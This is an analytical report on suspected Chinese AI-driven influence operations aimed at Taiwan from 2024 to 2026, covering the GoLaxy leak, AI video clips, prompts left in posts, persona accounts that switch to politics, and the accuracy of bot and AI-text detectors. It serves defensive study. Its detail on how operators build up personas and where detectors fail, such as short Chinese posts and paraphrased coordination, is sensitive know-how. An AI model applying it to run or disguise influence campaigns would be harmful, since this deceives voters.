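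Goldstein and Benson went further, writing in their essay that the company "struck again" before the 2024 election and that it recommended using bot networks, though the Chinese word in the weekly report, *wangjun*, can also mean human commenters who work together. The same passage attributes the corruption stories and deepfakes of that campaign to "China-aligned groups" rather than to GoLaxy. The New York Times was more cautious, reporting that it was unclear from the papers whether the company used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* likewise says only that the company "apparently" deployed such campaigns in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

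### Hong Kong and the US Congress

GoLaxy's main demonstration used the debate over the national security law, which Beijing used to crack down on dissent in Hong Kong. The company told the Academy's leaders that it had started with 180,000 Twitter users in the city and identified more than 3,000 people active on the issue and over 100 opinion leaders. The profiling memo makes this believable because its count of probable Hong Kong accounts is close to 180,000.

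It is harder to establish what happened next. According to the guest essay, GoLaxy then went after what it considered falsehoods with an army of fake profiles. The corresponding passage in GoLaxy's script is one sentence about rapidly rebutting the targets once the system had found them. It contains no example, date or number of posts, and the Chinese can be read as describing what the system does rather than something the company had done.

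A planning document describes a more modest operation. It proposes building up a batch of accounts on four platforms before a Hong Kong legislative election and using them to post calm, "rational" comments under accounts hostile to China, to split their followers. People would write the comments with help from an algorithm. The planners complained that they lacked special data and real tasks, and suggested attaching themselves to a "base" and a "bureau" whose names the document replaces with asterisks.

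The papers' material on the United States describes surveillance. Vanderbilt counted profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The New York Times reported that the 117 included former members and that all those listed were Republicans. The Online Citizen described a dashboard covering all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. Congress has 535 voting members, so these claims are very different, but a reader of the documents could easily confuse 117 members with the 117th Congress.

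The American election module described in the March 2024 specification would have tracked candidates' schedules, polls, betting odds, campaign money and swing states, mostly from public sources such as ABC News and the Federal Election Commission. It would also have included the order in which foreign leaders congratulated the winner. The specification has no function for posting messages. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

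### Hundreds of accounts, or four

In the script for the Academy, GoLaxy's team made its boldest claim about working personas, reporting that it had raised several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. Doublethink Lab looked for them and identified four accounts that it was confident the company operated. Engineers whose names and photographs appear elsewhere in the leak had followed or befriended two of the four. This is good evidence that GoLaxy operated those two, since its engineers would have few other reasons to connect with obscure fake accounts. One of the four was still active when the lab published its findings.

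The difference between hundreds and four does not prove the company lied, because platforms may have removed the other accounts and well-made ones would be hard to find. But according to Ohlberg, researchers judged the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files to be at an early stage and not yet part of any sophisticated campaign. She also notes the company struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money.

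The team had said much the same to the Academy. It warned that raising accounts abroad took a lot of money and technical work, and described its progress as the first step of a long march. Its plan for 2021 assigned groups of researchers to writing tools and user profiling, but named only one person for raising accounts. Benson told Vanderbilt's news service that people used to think cost, scale and human labour limited the reach of propaganda, and that the discovery of GoLaxy "showed those limits no longer apply." The company was still struggling with all three when these papers were written.

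Companies seeking contracts normally boast like this. Schneier (2025), in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, quoted reporting on such leaks that noted a number of American surveillance and propaganda firms had also begun as academic projects and then pursued government funding. GoLaxy's scripts end with a request for more resources and closer ties to the security ministry and the party's propaganda department. One much-quoted line, that GoPro had produced "certain political effects", refers in full to effects in China's own state departments, so it is a claim to have impressed officials in Beijing and is not evidence of what Taiwanese readers thought.

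Outside experts doubted the results more than the intentions. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told The New York Times that GoLaxy was "incredibly important" but questioned whether the Chinese could do what they said they could. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) that AI can help an influence operation, but that it is still unclear whether AI increases the impact.

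### GoLaxy's denial and the question of control

GoLaxy called the information about it "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denied any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said its products relied mainly on open data and that it did not specially collect data on US officials. If the papers are genuine, they contradict much of this. The 2021 plan has a section on raising accounts, and the company's name appears at the end of the weekly report on Taiwan's election. After The New York Times asked for comment, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website. Goldstein said he and his colleagues watched pages disappear almost in real time, including a whole section on relations with the government.

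The company also described itself as an independent business with no affiliation to any government body. Its state shareholders cast doubt on that claim, but a state shareholding does not establish who directs the company. In their essay, Goldstein and Benson acknowledged that nobody had publicly confirmed formal government control. Current and former American officials told The New York Times that Beijing might not direct the company from day to day, but that it endorsed the work and the Communist Party had ultimate control. The officials did not publish the intelligence behind that judgement.

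The structure of the industry makes it even harder to identify the customer behind a fake account. Ohlberg found that even minor Chinese cities with few links abroad now want their contractors to monitor Western social media and control thousands of inauthentic accounts, because a local scandal can break out on those platforms too. An account traced to a company like GoLaxy could therefore be working for a military unit that targets Taiwan, for a city government worried about scandal, or for the company's own sales demonstrations.

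## Signs of AI use from the 2025 recall votes to October 2026

Between the summer of 2025 and October 2026, fact-checkers, academics and intelligence officials found more and more AI-made material reaching Taiwanese readers, but they could seldom show both that AI had made it and that someone in China was responsible.

### The recall votes of 2025

In 2025 campaigners in Taiwan tried to remove dozens of opposition politicians before their terms ended. *An Analysis of False Information Surrounding the Taiwanese “Great Recall” Vote* (Li, 2025) calls this the "Great Recall". Taiwanese law lets a district's voters petition for a recall vote, and a legislator who loses one must give up the seat. The KMT and its allies held a narrow majority in parliament, which the DPP might have overturned if enough seats had fallen vacant. In the first round, on 26 July, people voted on 24 KMT legislators and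 one city mayor. A second round followed in August, and all the targeted politicians kept their posts.

FactLink, a Taiwanese fact-checking group, studied AI-made videos aimed at recall campaigners. Its founder, Summer Chen, described "mini clips" a few seconds long, with no text or story but a strong emotional pull. They spread mostly through Facebook's short-video feed, according to TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan’s Democracy*. Fact-checkers cannot check a clip that makes no claim. Mary Ma, FactLink's head of investigations, said that people who shared the clips often knew AI had made them and did not care, so an "AI-generated" label would probably have made little difference.

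FactLink had good evidence of AI use, because many of the clips still carried the watermark of the software that had made them. Most of that software was Chinese. Chen said the group could prove that the tools were Chinese but not that China had run the campaign. A reporter in TaiwanPlus' *Facebook Pages Used to Spread Election Disinformation* blurred this distinction by saying that most of the "AI tools or videos" came from China. People in Taiwan can also use Chinese video generators, and Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, apparently used foreign ones in 2024.

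The origin of another fake from the same campaign is even less certain. AI-altered videos showed the former president, Tsai Ing-wen, endorsing the recall, and drew thousands of interactions. Experts and officials suspected a coordinated campaign with a possible Chinese link, according to *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public log of AI incidents. On their face, the videos supported the recall, which Beijing opposed. A Chinese operator might have made a clumsy fake to embarrass the recall campaign, but so might a Taiwanese opponent, and an overeager supporter could have made the videos in earnest.

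Doublethink Lab found a China-linked operation that did not need AI. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the lab identified 51 accounts that posed as Taiwanese women and published 91 posts in an attempt to interfere in the recalls. The accounts averaged fewer than two posts each, and a stolen photograph would have been enough to set each one up.

By this time AI-made video was so common in Taiwan that the use of AI was weak evidence of who had made a video. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Artificial Applause* describes YouTube channels that used AI avatars to praise Taiwan with invented stories. In one popular type, European or Middle Eastern nobles with incurable diseases came to Taiwan and were saved by doctors who combined Western and traditional Chinese medicine. Beijing would gain little from praising Taiwan to its own people, so the motive was more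 likely advertising money. People with that motive can also make political videos.

### The bureau's January 2026 report on Chinese firms

In January 2026 the National Security Bureau published its analysis of Chinese influence operations in 2025. According to Taipei Times, the bureau said that China's internet regulator, the Ministry of State Security and the military's Political Work Department had hired technology companies to gather personal data on Taiwanese politicians and opinion leaders, including their connections and their views on China. The companies also compiled polls and monitored candidates' social media.

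Other work came closer to running personas. The bureau said Chinese companies had been told to build a database of online commentators and write programs to manage bot accounts. It said they had developed AI models that collect data on the public, generate videos automatically and deliver them to chosen audiences. They had also been asked, as part of work on "intelligent voice systems", to place job advertisements that would trick Taiwanese people into sending in voice recordings. The bureau was presumably worried about synthetic speech, since a mainland accent would give away a supposedly Taiwanese speaker.

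The bureau also said that the marketing firms Haixunshe, Haimai and Huya had created fake news websites, and that a company called Wubianjie had run content farms through Facebook pages. New Kerala, an Indian news site, reported this from CNA's coverage.

If the bureau is right, this case involved both AI use and Chinese direction, but the public cannot verify much of its account. The bureau's description of firms that compile files on politicians and manage bot accounts closely matches the GoLaxy documents, which had been public for months. The bureau may have had its own sources, but if it relied partly on the leak, its report is not independent confirmation. Evidence that a firm developed such a system also doesn't show that anyone used it on Taiwanese voters.

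The report gave more detail about an episode in April 2025, when operators hijacked more than a dozen accounts on PTT, the Taiwanese discussion board, during Chinese military exercises around the island. They hid their location using hacked household devices and rented overseas servers, and spread false claims that China had blockaded Taiwan's gas shipments and that Chinese warships had come within 24 nautical miles of the island. A stolen account already has a real history, so the operator doesn't need to invent one with AI.

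The bureau counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up 62 per cent from 28,216 in 2024, and 2.314 million pieces of disinformation, up 7 per cent from 2.159 million. Operators may have been running more accounts that each posted less about politics, as a patient persona would. It is equally possible that the bureau got better at finding accounts.

### Two prompts left in posts

Investigators usually have to infer AI use from a text's style or from error-prone software. In February 2026 a team led by Austin Wang, the political scientist who had studied content farms in earlier Taiwanese elections, found much more direct evidence in a post by a Chinese content farm. Whoever ran the farm had pasted in an article along with a line of the instructions given to the AI. The line asked for the article to be rewritten in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience, in no more than 500 words and without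 losing historical accuracy. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but Wang's team found it in the post's editing history.

The line is valuable because it records what the operator wanted. Jao argues that it shows the operator meant to reach Taiwan in particular, rather than all readers of traditional characters, who also include people in Hong Kong and many Chinese communities overseas. An investigator could not have learned that from the finished article.

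The prompt is weaker evidence on other points. The request for traditional characters suggests that the original was in simplified ones, but people in Singapore and Malaysia use those too, so the case for a Chinese origin depends on what else Wang's team knew about the farm. The instruction to keep the history accurate isn't political, and the article could have been harmless filler, which content farms publish in large amounts. The prompt also shows AI being used to adapt an existing text for new readers, which is much simpler than keeping up an invented personality.

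Some coverage of the discovery made stronger claims. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Generated Propaganda Targets Taiwanese Social Media* (2026) describes Chinese-operated Facebook pages that used AI to generate propaganda, and classifies the harm to Taiwanese communities as already occurring. This entry should not count as a second source because the OECD compiles its log from news articles. The OECD also labels the summary as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

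In June a similar mistake exposed a different publisher, when a Facebook community called "I am a Taipei person" published a post with the AI instructions still in it and somebody took a screenshot. The community was one of a series, each named after the people of a different place and all controlled by the company LIFE生活網 (roughly, "Life Net"). The company used AI to rewrite articles from pro-China media in colloquial Taiwanese style and expected one editor to manage more than 100 pages, according to *我是台北人發文翻車！忘刪AI指令遭截圖 遭起底狂貼親中媒體帶風向* (2026) from 三立新聞網 (SET News). The outlet generally favours the DPP.

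In this case, the use of AI is clear, and so is the deception, since readers thought they were hearing from their neighbours, but it is not clear that China directed the pages. The outlet itself warned only that they could become a tool of cognitive warfare. A publisher that needs to fill 100 pages has a commercial reason to recycle whatever articles are cheap and popular, and some of those will come from pro-China media. Even so, the articles may affect readers in Taipei in much the same way whether or not Beijing ordered them.

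### What platforms and AI companies can see

Meta removed a China-based network in March 2026. Its Chinese origin is more certain than in any of the cases above, because Meta could see the operators' connections and payments, which outside researchers rarely can. But the network seems to have been run by hand.

That "seems" is necessary because Meta did not have to determine whether a person or a program wrote the posts. As Jao notes, the company focuses on how accounts behave rather than on what they post. It can remove a network for hiding its location and its operators. The lack of any sign of AI in such a case is therefore only weak evidence that the operators did not use it.

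AI companies can see what a user asks a model to do but not always where the result goes. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The user also asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but OpenAI later saw signs that the campaign might have gone ahead with other tools. This account comes from *從 2026年 2月 Open AI報告看中共「網路特戰」*, a commentary by 洪 (2026), a political scientist at Taiwan's National Cheng Kung University.

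OpenAI was able to link AI use to someone working for the Chinese state, which most of the Taiwanese evidence does not do. The target was Japanese, so the case is not an example of Chinese officials using AI against Taiwan, but it makes such use more plausible. 洪 also concluded from OpenAI's report that an operator's stock of accounts and ability to distribute posts across platforms matter more than whether AI wrote the content. An operator who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company.

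### What the count of 2.5 million includes

The bureau warned the public more often as the local elections approached. In a spring 2026 report to parliament, it said it had found about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages. New Kerala's *Taiwan Warns of Chinese Election Meddling via AI Disinfo and Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that the bureau expected China to use deepfakes in the campaign, publish fake opinion polls, set up illegal betting rings, pay for group tours to China and buy farm produce from friendly counties. Most of these methods are older than generative AI.

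The 48 per cent rise the bureau reported to parliament in October was from 1.69 million items in the first nine months of 2025 to more than 2.5 million in the same months of 2026. Reuters described the items as "disputed or false" information in AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026), a broader category than the "disinformation" of the January headlines. A disputed item could be a lie, an opinion or a true story told in a slanted way.

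The count also includes items on energy, food security and defence policy that have no direct connection with the elections, as well as items on the platforms and images of particular candidates. The bureau said that Chinese state media often started a story, which paid commenters and public relations firms then spread through content farms, AI-generated videos, fake accounts and large numbers of comments. Because the total combines all of these, it does not show how many items involved AI. It also does not show how many people saw them.

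Reuters reported that the bureau believed Beijing was stepping up its operations ahead of the vote. The bureau's figures support this less than the headline increase suggests. If the spring report covered the first quarter and used the same method, its 860,000 messages leave about 1.64 million for the next six months, or about 820,000 a quarter. By the same arithmetic, the last quarter of 2025 had about 620,000. On those assumptions, most of the rise came by the end of March, eight months before the election, and the pace stayed roughly level through September. The count does not cover October and November, when a late surge could have come.

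The bureau's figures depend on decisions that outsiders cannot check without seeing the messages, especially about which messages came from China. This does not mean that the bureau invented the increase.

### Wellness pages and friendly strangers

One tactic in the bureau's reports is easier to test because it leaves visible evidence. The bureau said that Wubianjie, the company it had accused of running content farms, operated accounts on Facebook, Threads and X that posted mostly about harmless subjects but occasionally slipped in political messages. In April 2026 the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) published an example. A Facebook page called "50 Plus Healthy Life" offered wellness advice to older Taiwanese readers. In March, soon after the United States had joined Israel's war on Iran, the page published a long post arguing that Iran did not need to defeat the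 Americans, only to make the war costly enough to weaken their resolve. The post later disappeared, but RSF had obtained a screenshot, according to The Online Citizen's *Chinese marketing firm embedded pro-Beijing narratives in Taiwan lifestyle pages, RSF finds* (2026).

The essay's argument closely resembled those in Chinese state media, which would prove little by itself. It looks suspicious here because a page on healthy ageing has no obvious reason to publish an essay on military strategy, or to remove it afterwards. The message would also suit Beijing, because Taiwan relies on American support. RSF's finding concerns a Chinese company and its method. The post is not evidence of AI use, since a person could write one long essay a month without help.

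In June, NewsGuard reported on 294 fake dating accounts on Threads, which it thought were "primed to do political mischief" before the November elections. This was a prediction, and fraudsters also commonly use fake dating profiles to steal money. NewsGuard suspected a political purpose because Chinese operations had used attractive women as bait before, in the recall votes and in December 2025. The December campaign posted 115 videos with invented quotations from Japanese influencers to argue that the Ryukyu islands belong to China.

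The DPP's China department went further in August, warning that operators could use AI to imitate Taiwanese speech and local concerns, run invented characters and enter private groups with them. It also warned of messages tailored to a voter's age, job, district and politics, and of deepfakes released too close to the vote for anyone to respond. 簡 (2026), in *AI假冒台灣網友帶風向 民進黨點名中國介選3大手法再升級*, reported these as risks that might appear during the campaign. The department gave no example of an AI-run persona already in use, and the DPP was itself competing in the election.

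On 20 October, 39 days before the vote, national security officials said China was using GoLaxy's system and others like it to generate large numbers of false identities and accounts, and warned of wellness accounts that would later switch to politics, according to 三立新聞網's *習近平伸手介選／中共AI滲透網路社群 養生帳號暗藏反轉「洗腦」危機*. Another of the outlet's headlines that morning was about Chinese AI sorting Taiwanese people into four types. GoLaxy's leaked plan had also used four categories, so at least some of the briefing may have come from papers written years earlier rather than from accounts that officials caught in 2026.

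The officials also warned about accounts that pretend to belong to the side they want to damage. They said they were working with Meta and other platforms to remove fake accounts and trying to warn the public about false stories before they spread, according to 三立新聞網's *習近平伸手介選／「深偽、反串帳號」亂大選！國安官員揭台灣反制手段*. A warning about wellness accounts is hard to act on, however, because until such an account turns political, its posts look like those of any Taiwanese person who shares health tips.

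## The Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab findings, November 2026

In October and November 2026, a team from Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab found accounts switching from everyday subjects to politics, as Taiwanese officials had warned. The public account of this research comes from Barnes's article in The New York Times. The Brazilian site InfoMoney had published a translation by 24 November, four days before the vote, and webindia123 carried a detailed summary by the Indian news agency ANI on polling day.

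The study's findings came out on 24 November, too early to cover any last-minute burst of posts before the 2026 vote. In 2024, fake accounts made most of their posts about Lai's supposed son on the day before the vote.

### A tool that compares language

The team began looking for AI disinformation directed from China after learning from the GoLaxy leak what the company was developing. In August 2025, Vanderbilt University reported that Benson and Goldstein had called on academic researchers to "work urgently" to map how AI and online influence campaigns were coming together. Because the researchers knew what GoLaxy had planned, they were less likely to overlook an obvious case of it. They may also have been readier than other people to see AI in an ambiguous account, so the details of their method are important.

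Vanderbilt built a tool that looks for differences in language patterns, tone and word choice between human users and automated accounts. The team used it to detect what webindia123 calls traditional, hybrid and AI-powered inauthentic activity.

This kind of tool can help show whether AI writes an account's posts, but not whether the account is fake or who runs it. The team therefore needed other evidence to call an account inauthentic, such as coordinated posting or a false biography. The summary does not describe that evidence.

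### Traditional, hybrid and AI-powered accounts

The summary does not define the three categories either, but they most likely describe how much of the work AI does. If so, the network that Graphika exposed in 2023 would count as traditional, because its operators copied links and pasted identical posts. Software would do the writing for an AI-powered account, while software and a person would share the work for a hybrid account.

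The number of accounts in each category affects what the findings mean, but webindia123 gives no breakdown. If nine in ten were traditional, the team mostly found an old method still in use, whereas if most were AI-powered, Taiwan faced something nobody had documented in its earlier elections. The headline on Barnes's article, about AI-driven fake personas, would fit either result.

The best-described mixture is the "cyberborg", the researchers' term for a cyborg account that combines AI-generated images with material from human operators. A generated face has no real owner for an investigator to find, unlike a stolen photograph, such as the one that led to the engineer in Nepal in 2024. Human writers are still useful because they can respond sensibly to a reply or pick up a joke that is going around Taiwan that week.

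The Vanderbilt tool would also likely misclassify cyborg accounts as human, because it compares language and a person writes their posts. The team probably recognised these accounts by their pictures or behaviour instead.

For example, some of the accounts posted during regular business hours, which the researchers took as a sign that people, and not only software, might be managing them. This is modest evidence, because software can also follow a timetable, and GoLaxy had planned for each of its personas to keep to a single time zone. According to 洪, experts who discussed the BBC's investigation of fake videos went a little further and saw office-hours posting as the mark of a professional team. The posting hours do not show who would have employed such a team, because Taipei and Beijing share a time zone.

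Public holidays could help to distinguish mainland operators from Taiwanese ones. Most offices in mainland China close for about a week from 1 October, when Taiwanese offices are generally open. If the accounts became less active that week and more active again afterwards, their operators were probably following a mainland calendar. The study period included that week, but the summary does not mention any such check.

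### From Instagram pictures to political posts on Threads

The researchers described how one type of account developed. The operator started on Instagram and posted provocative AI-generated images for months. These were probably the sexually suggestive pictures that Barnes lists among the accounts' early posts, along with food, animals and celebrities. Such pictures attract followers, and months of posts give an account a posting history.

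The operator then began posting about politics on Threads. Moving there is easy because Threads lets people sign up with an Instagram account and keep the same name and picture, and some of their followers may join them. According to webindia123, the operators introduced political messages gradually as the elections approached, which the researchers interpreted as a deliberate effort to build credibility and a following first.

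The slow approach differs from an earlier operation that also used attractive strangers. NewsGuard reported that during the 2025 recall votes, the 51 accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites all posted the same slogan, "I am Taiwanese, and I oppose pan-green" (the DPP and its allies). Anyone could have found the whole group by searching for that sentence. Such a search would not find an account that spends months building up its own collection of pictures and then turns to politics in its own words.

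The accounts' change of subject may have an innocent explanation, since real people also post more about politics as an election approaches, even if they normally post about daily life. To show that the change was suspicious, the team would need to compare these accounts with ordinary Taiwanese accounts over the same months, and the summary includes no such comparison. The AI-generated images make an innocent explanation less likely for the Instagram accounts, at least where the operator presented the person in the pictures as real.

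Even then, the months of pictures may not have been part of a political plan. People also use provocative images to make money from subscriptions, advertising or fraud, and they can sell accounts that have many followers. A political operator could have bought one in September and begun posting from it in October. To an outsider, that account would look the same as one run by a single team from the start, though a change in writing style around the time of the sale might reveal it.

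In June 2026, before the study came out, an expert told Focus Taiwan reporters Wen and Shih about accounts that attract followers with lifestyle content and switch to political messages during elections. The expert linked them to the Boundless Group in Qinhuangdao, China, and said that it used AI to rewrite Chinese articles in Taiwanese style and spread them through non-political fan pages. "Boundless" is a translation of Wubianjie, which appears to be the company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had accused of running content farms. The accounts in the November study had invented owners with faces and private lives, which a fan page doesn't need.

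An earlier essay, Schneier's *Political Disinformation and AI*, comes closer. It describes a hypothetical AI-powered personal account that mostly behaves normally, posting about its fake everyday life and joining interest groups, and only occasionally posts a political message. The cyborg accounts did part of this. AI supplied their pictures, but people still did other work that Schneier had imagined AI doing. If the team's AI-powered accounts wrote their own daily posts, they would match his description much better, but the summary gives no example of one.

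### Critics of the DPP and its supposed supporters

Once they turned political, some accounts directly accused the DPP of corruption and ineffective government. Accounts in the 2023 network that Graphika identified had made similar complaints, as had the DPP's real opponents.

Other accounts appeared to support the DPP administration. According to webindia123, they interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified narratives favourable to Beijing. The summary does not specify the kind of interaction, but it could have included reposts or replies. Reposts would show pro-China messages to the accounts' own followers, who may include real DPP voters who would never follow a pro-China account. Even a reply that disagrees with a post can draw attention to it.

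Real DPP supporters can produce the same pattern, because they often argue with pro-China accounts and some inadvertently give those accounts a larger audience. A supposed supporter's account would be more suspicious if it kept returning to the same few pro-China accounts, reposted them without objecting, or responded within minutes of each new post. The team's finding fits a warning from security officials in October about people who pose online as supporters of the side they want to damage. That makes it more important to know how the researchers distinguished impostors from real supporters who argue with pro-China accounts.

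### Patience and the cost of waiting

Benson said the operators had patiently developed synthetic identities over long periods before using them for politics, and that AI was making it easier to create identities that could gain credibility within a social network.

Operators had already used waiting as a tactic in 2021, when they left fake Facebook accounts dormant before using them to spread false stories. A dormant account costs almost nothing to keep, but it looks empty to anyone who checks it. The accounts in the November study kept posting while they waited, which used to require someone to find or make new material for each of them for months. GoLaxy's engineers had complained about the expense of raising accounts abroad. If software can produce a fresh set of pictures in minutes, an operator can afford to run more personas and start them earlier.

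This probably explains much of the patience that Benson described, but the cyborg accounts suggest that the operation saved only some staff time. As long as people write the posts and handle the replies, each extra persona takes more of their time. An operation that automated both tasks could run far more accounts with the same staff.

webindia123 also reports similarities with interference in other countries' elections, including the use of entertainment feeds to circulate political narratives. It does not name the countries. A shared tactic would not show that the same people were responsible, because any operator can copy a method that seems to work.

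### No evidence of messages for individual voters

In its study of Taiwan's 2026 local elections, the team did not establish that anyone had used the individually targeted messages that GoLaxy had planned. The GoLaxy discovery had made such messages the main worry. CPS-VO's *Vanderbilt Researchers Warn*, a summary of Benson and Goldstein's 2025 essay, lists among its key findings that campaigns can now deliver "hyper-personalized messaging, tailored down to individuals".

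The result also does not fit easily with what Taiwan's security officials said in October. According to 三立新聞網, they said that China was using GoLaxy's system and similar ones to personalise persuasion, as well as to target particular groups and spread defeatism. The officials may have had intelligence that the researchers lacked. They may also have been describing what the systems could do rather than messages that voters had received.

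The strength of the negative finding depends on where the team looked. An operator who wanted to play on one voter's fears would be more likely to use private messages than public posts, which anyone can read. Outside researchers normally cannot see private messages unless the recipient shares them. Replies address one person but remain visible to others. If the team read large numbers of replies and found none that seemed tailored to the recipient, that would be evidence against targeting in public, but only weak evidence against targeting in private conversations.

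The accounts in the study may not be GoLaxy's. The company's papers prompted the research, but webindia123 does not report that the team traced any of the accounts to GoLaxy. The summary mentions no evidence like the engineers' connections that had tied two earlier accounts to the company. The absence of targeted messages therefore does not show that GoLaxy failed to build its system or chose not to use it. The researchers said they would continue to monitor China-linked disinformation aimed at Taiwan.

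### Missing figures and an unnamed operator

The summary gives neither the number of accounts the team examined nor the number it judged inauthentic. A small office, or even one person with a strong interest in politics, could run twenty inauthentic accounts, but several thousand would require an organisation. The number examined matters too, because a tool that checks a very large number of accounts will wrongly flag some real people even if it is usually right. The summary gives no error rate, so readers cannot estimate how many.

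It gives no figures for reach either. Views of the political posts alone, especially by users in Taiwan, would be a better measure of reach than follower counts. Followers whom an account attracted with suggestive pictures may have scrolled past its political posts, and some may not have lived in Taiwan or been old enough to vote.

The wording on who was responsible varies. The summary first alleges that China is deploying the personas, later describes the subject of the research as "China-directed" operations, and ends with the looser phrase "China-linked". The translated introduction to Barnes's article says only that groups aligned with Beijing are believed to be in control. Neither text names an agency or company, or gives the evidence linking the accounts to China.

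Doublethink Lab's figure of 25 million views on Threads, which CNA reported on 4 December, cannot replace the missing figures for the November study, because the two may cover different accounts. The suspected China-linked accounts in CNA's report were mostly critical of the DPP, as were some in the November study, but CNA credits the findings to Doublethink Lab and does not mention Vanderbilt.

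## How researchers identify AI personas and trace them to China

To claim that China ran AI personas in Taiwan, researchers must make two separate inferences. They first infer from an account's posts and behaviour that it is fake or that its operator uses AI, then try to identify the operator. They can measure a detection method's error rate by testing it on accounts whose nature they already know. They have no comparable test for attribution, because operators rarely admit to running the accounts.

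### What a classifier measures

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into groups. It gives a social media account a score, and the researchers choose the score above which they treat an account as suspicious. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), a paper about teaching people to recognise online manipulation, lists four kinds of information that such programs use: an account's profile, content, timing and connections to other accounts.

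Many classifiers that analyze content measure how predictable the text is. A language model builds sentences from words that are likely to follow one another, so text full of likely words gets a higher AI score. Other classifiers learn the differences between human and AI writing by training on many examples of both. Vanderbilt's tool uses this general kind of evidence.

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an account's behaviour by writing its history as a string of letters, with a different letter for original posts, reposts and replies. It then compresses the string as a computer compresses a file. A repetitive string shrinks more than a varied one, so the compressed size gives a rough measure of how mechanical the account is. The classifier combines this measure with profile details and AI-text scores for all the account's posts.

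The classifier reached accuracies of 98.46 and 97.50 per cent on two public test sets, but these figures probably overstate its ability. In one set, the bots date from 2023 but the human accounts were collected several years earlier, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell older accounts from newer ones. The other set comes from a simulated social network.

Researchers can identify troll accounts more accurately from what they do than from what they write. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared 99 accounts that Reddit had tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency with ordinary users. A classifier given only the order and type of each account's actions scored 94.9 per cent, against 91.2 per cent for one given the text. (The score, macro-F1, combines the share of trolls caught with the share of flags that were right, and gives trolls and ordinary users equal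 weight.) When limited to an account's first three actions, the classifiers scored 91.4 and 74.2 per cent. All 99 accounts belonged to one Russian operation and were active between 2015 and 2018, so accounts run by a Chinese contractor's staff in 2026 might not be distinguishable in the same way.

To catch a persona that switches from food to politics, researchers would have to track the topics of its posts as well as other changes in its behaviour. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) divided each account's history into segments and measured how much each segment differed from the ones before. Real users changed moderately, while some bots hardly changed and others changed drastically. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways. However, the method records whether a post contains text,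 links, hashtags or pictures, not what it is about, so an account that swapped pictures of noodles for pictures of politicians would look much the same as before.

Connections between accounts are often the best evidence that they are coordinated. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence operations on Telegram, researchers turned to these connections because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with human-run ones. Researchers look for groups of accounts that share the same links within a short time, use the same hashtags or post almost simultaneously. Graphika used this method to find much of the network it identified in 2023.

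Generative AI makes exact wording less useful for identifying coordinated accounts. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared operations from 2016 and 2024 and found a shift from mass reposting to messages that expressed the same meaning in different words, which may be a sign of generative AI. Software can also compare meanings, but two real KMT supporters who watched the same press conference will also write posts with the same meaning.

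Some AI image and video generators add a visible watermark, like the ones FactLink found on clips from the recall campaign, and some record the software's name in the file's metadata. These traces can show that a picture or clip was made with AI, but they don't prove that an account is fake, because a real person can also use an AI-made profile picture.

### Accuracy on short posts and in Chinese

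Most published accuracy figures come from English texts longer than a typical social media post. In a more relevant test, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals (*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, 2026).

They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. Their best detector scored 0.98 in English but only 0.73 in Chinese, by far the lowest of the 17 languages. Given one human and one AI-written post in Chinese, it would rate the human post as more machine-like about a quarter of the time. Short posts were also harder to classify. Across all languages, the AUC was 0.92 for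 posts under 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150.

Judging a whole account works much better than judging one post. On real bots from Twitter, the team's best score was 0.72 for single posts and 0.99 when it averaged all of an account's posts. About 20 posts were enough to reach 0.97. Those bots had posted messages that gave them away, so they were easier to catch than most. Averaging should still help with Chinese accounts because random errors partly cancel out, but it cannot help a real user whose natural style the detector mistakes for AI every time. A persona that has posted for months also gives investigators more text to average.

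AI-written Chinese is easier to detect in longer texts, at least for a detector trained on similar texts. In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on news articles in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, most of them several hundred characters long. Ready-made detectors had average scores between 0.48 and 0.93 across nine language models. Three of them scored 0.98 or 0.99 after retraining on similar articles. DeepSeek-R1, the model GoLaxy advertised on its website, was among the hardest to detect, and the best ready-made detector scored 0.77 on its articles.

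Qing and colleagues also tried asking a chatbot whether articles were written by AI, as many readers might. GPT-4o correctly identified every human article, but it recognised only 1 to 7 per cent of the AI articles, depending on which model had written them, and called the rest human. It did far better when given a few labelled examples to compare.

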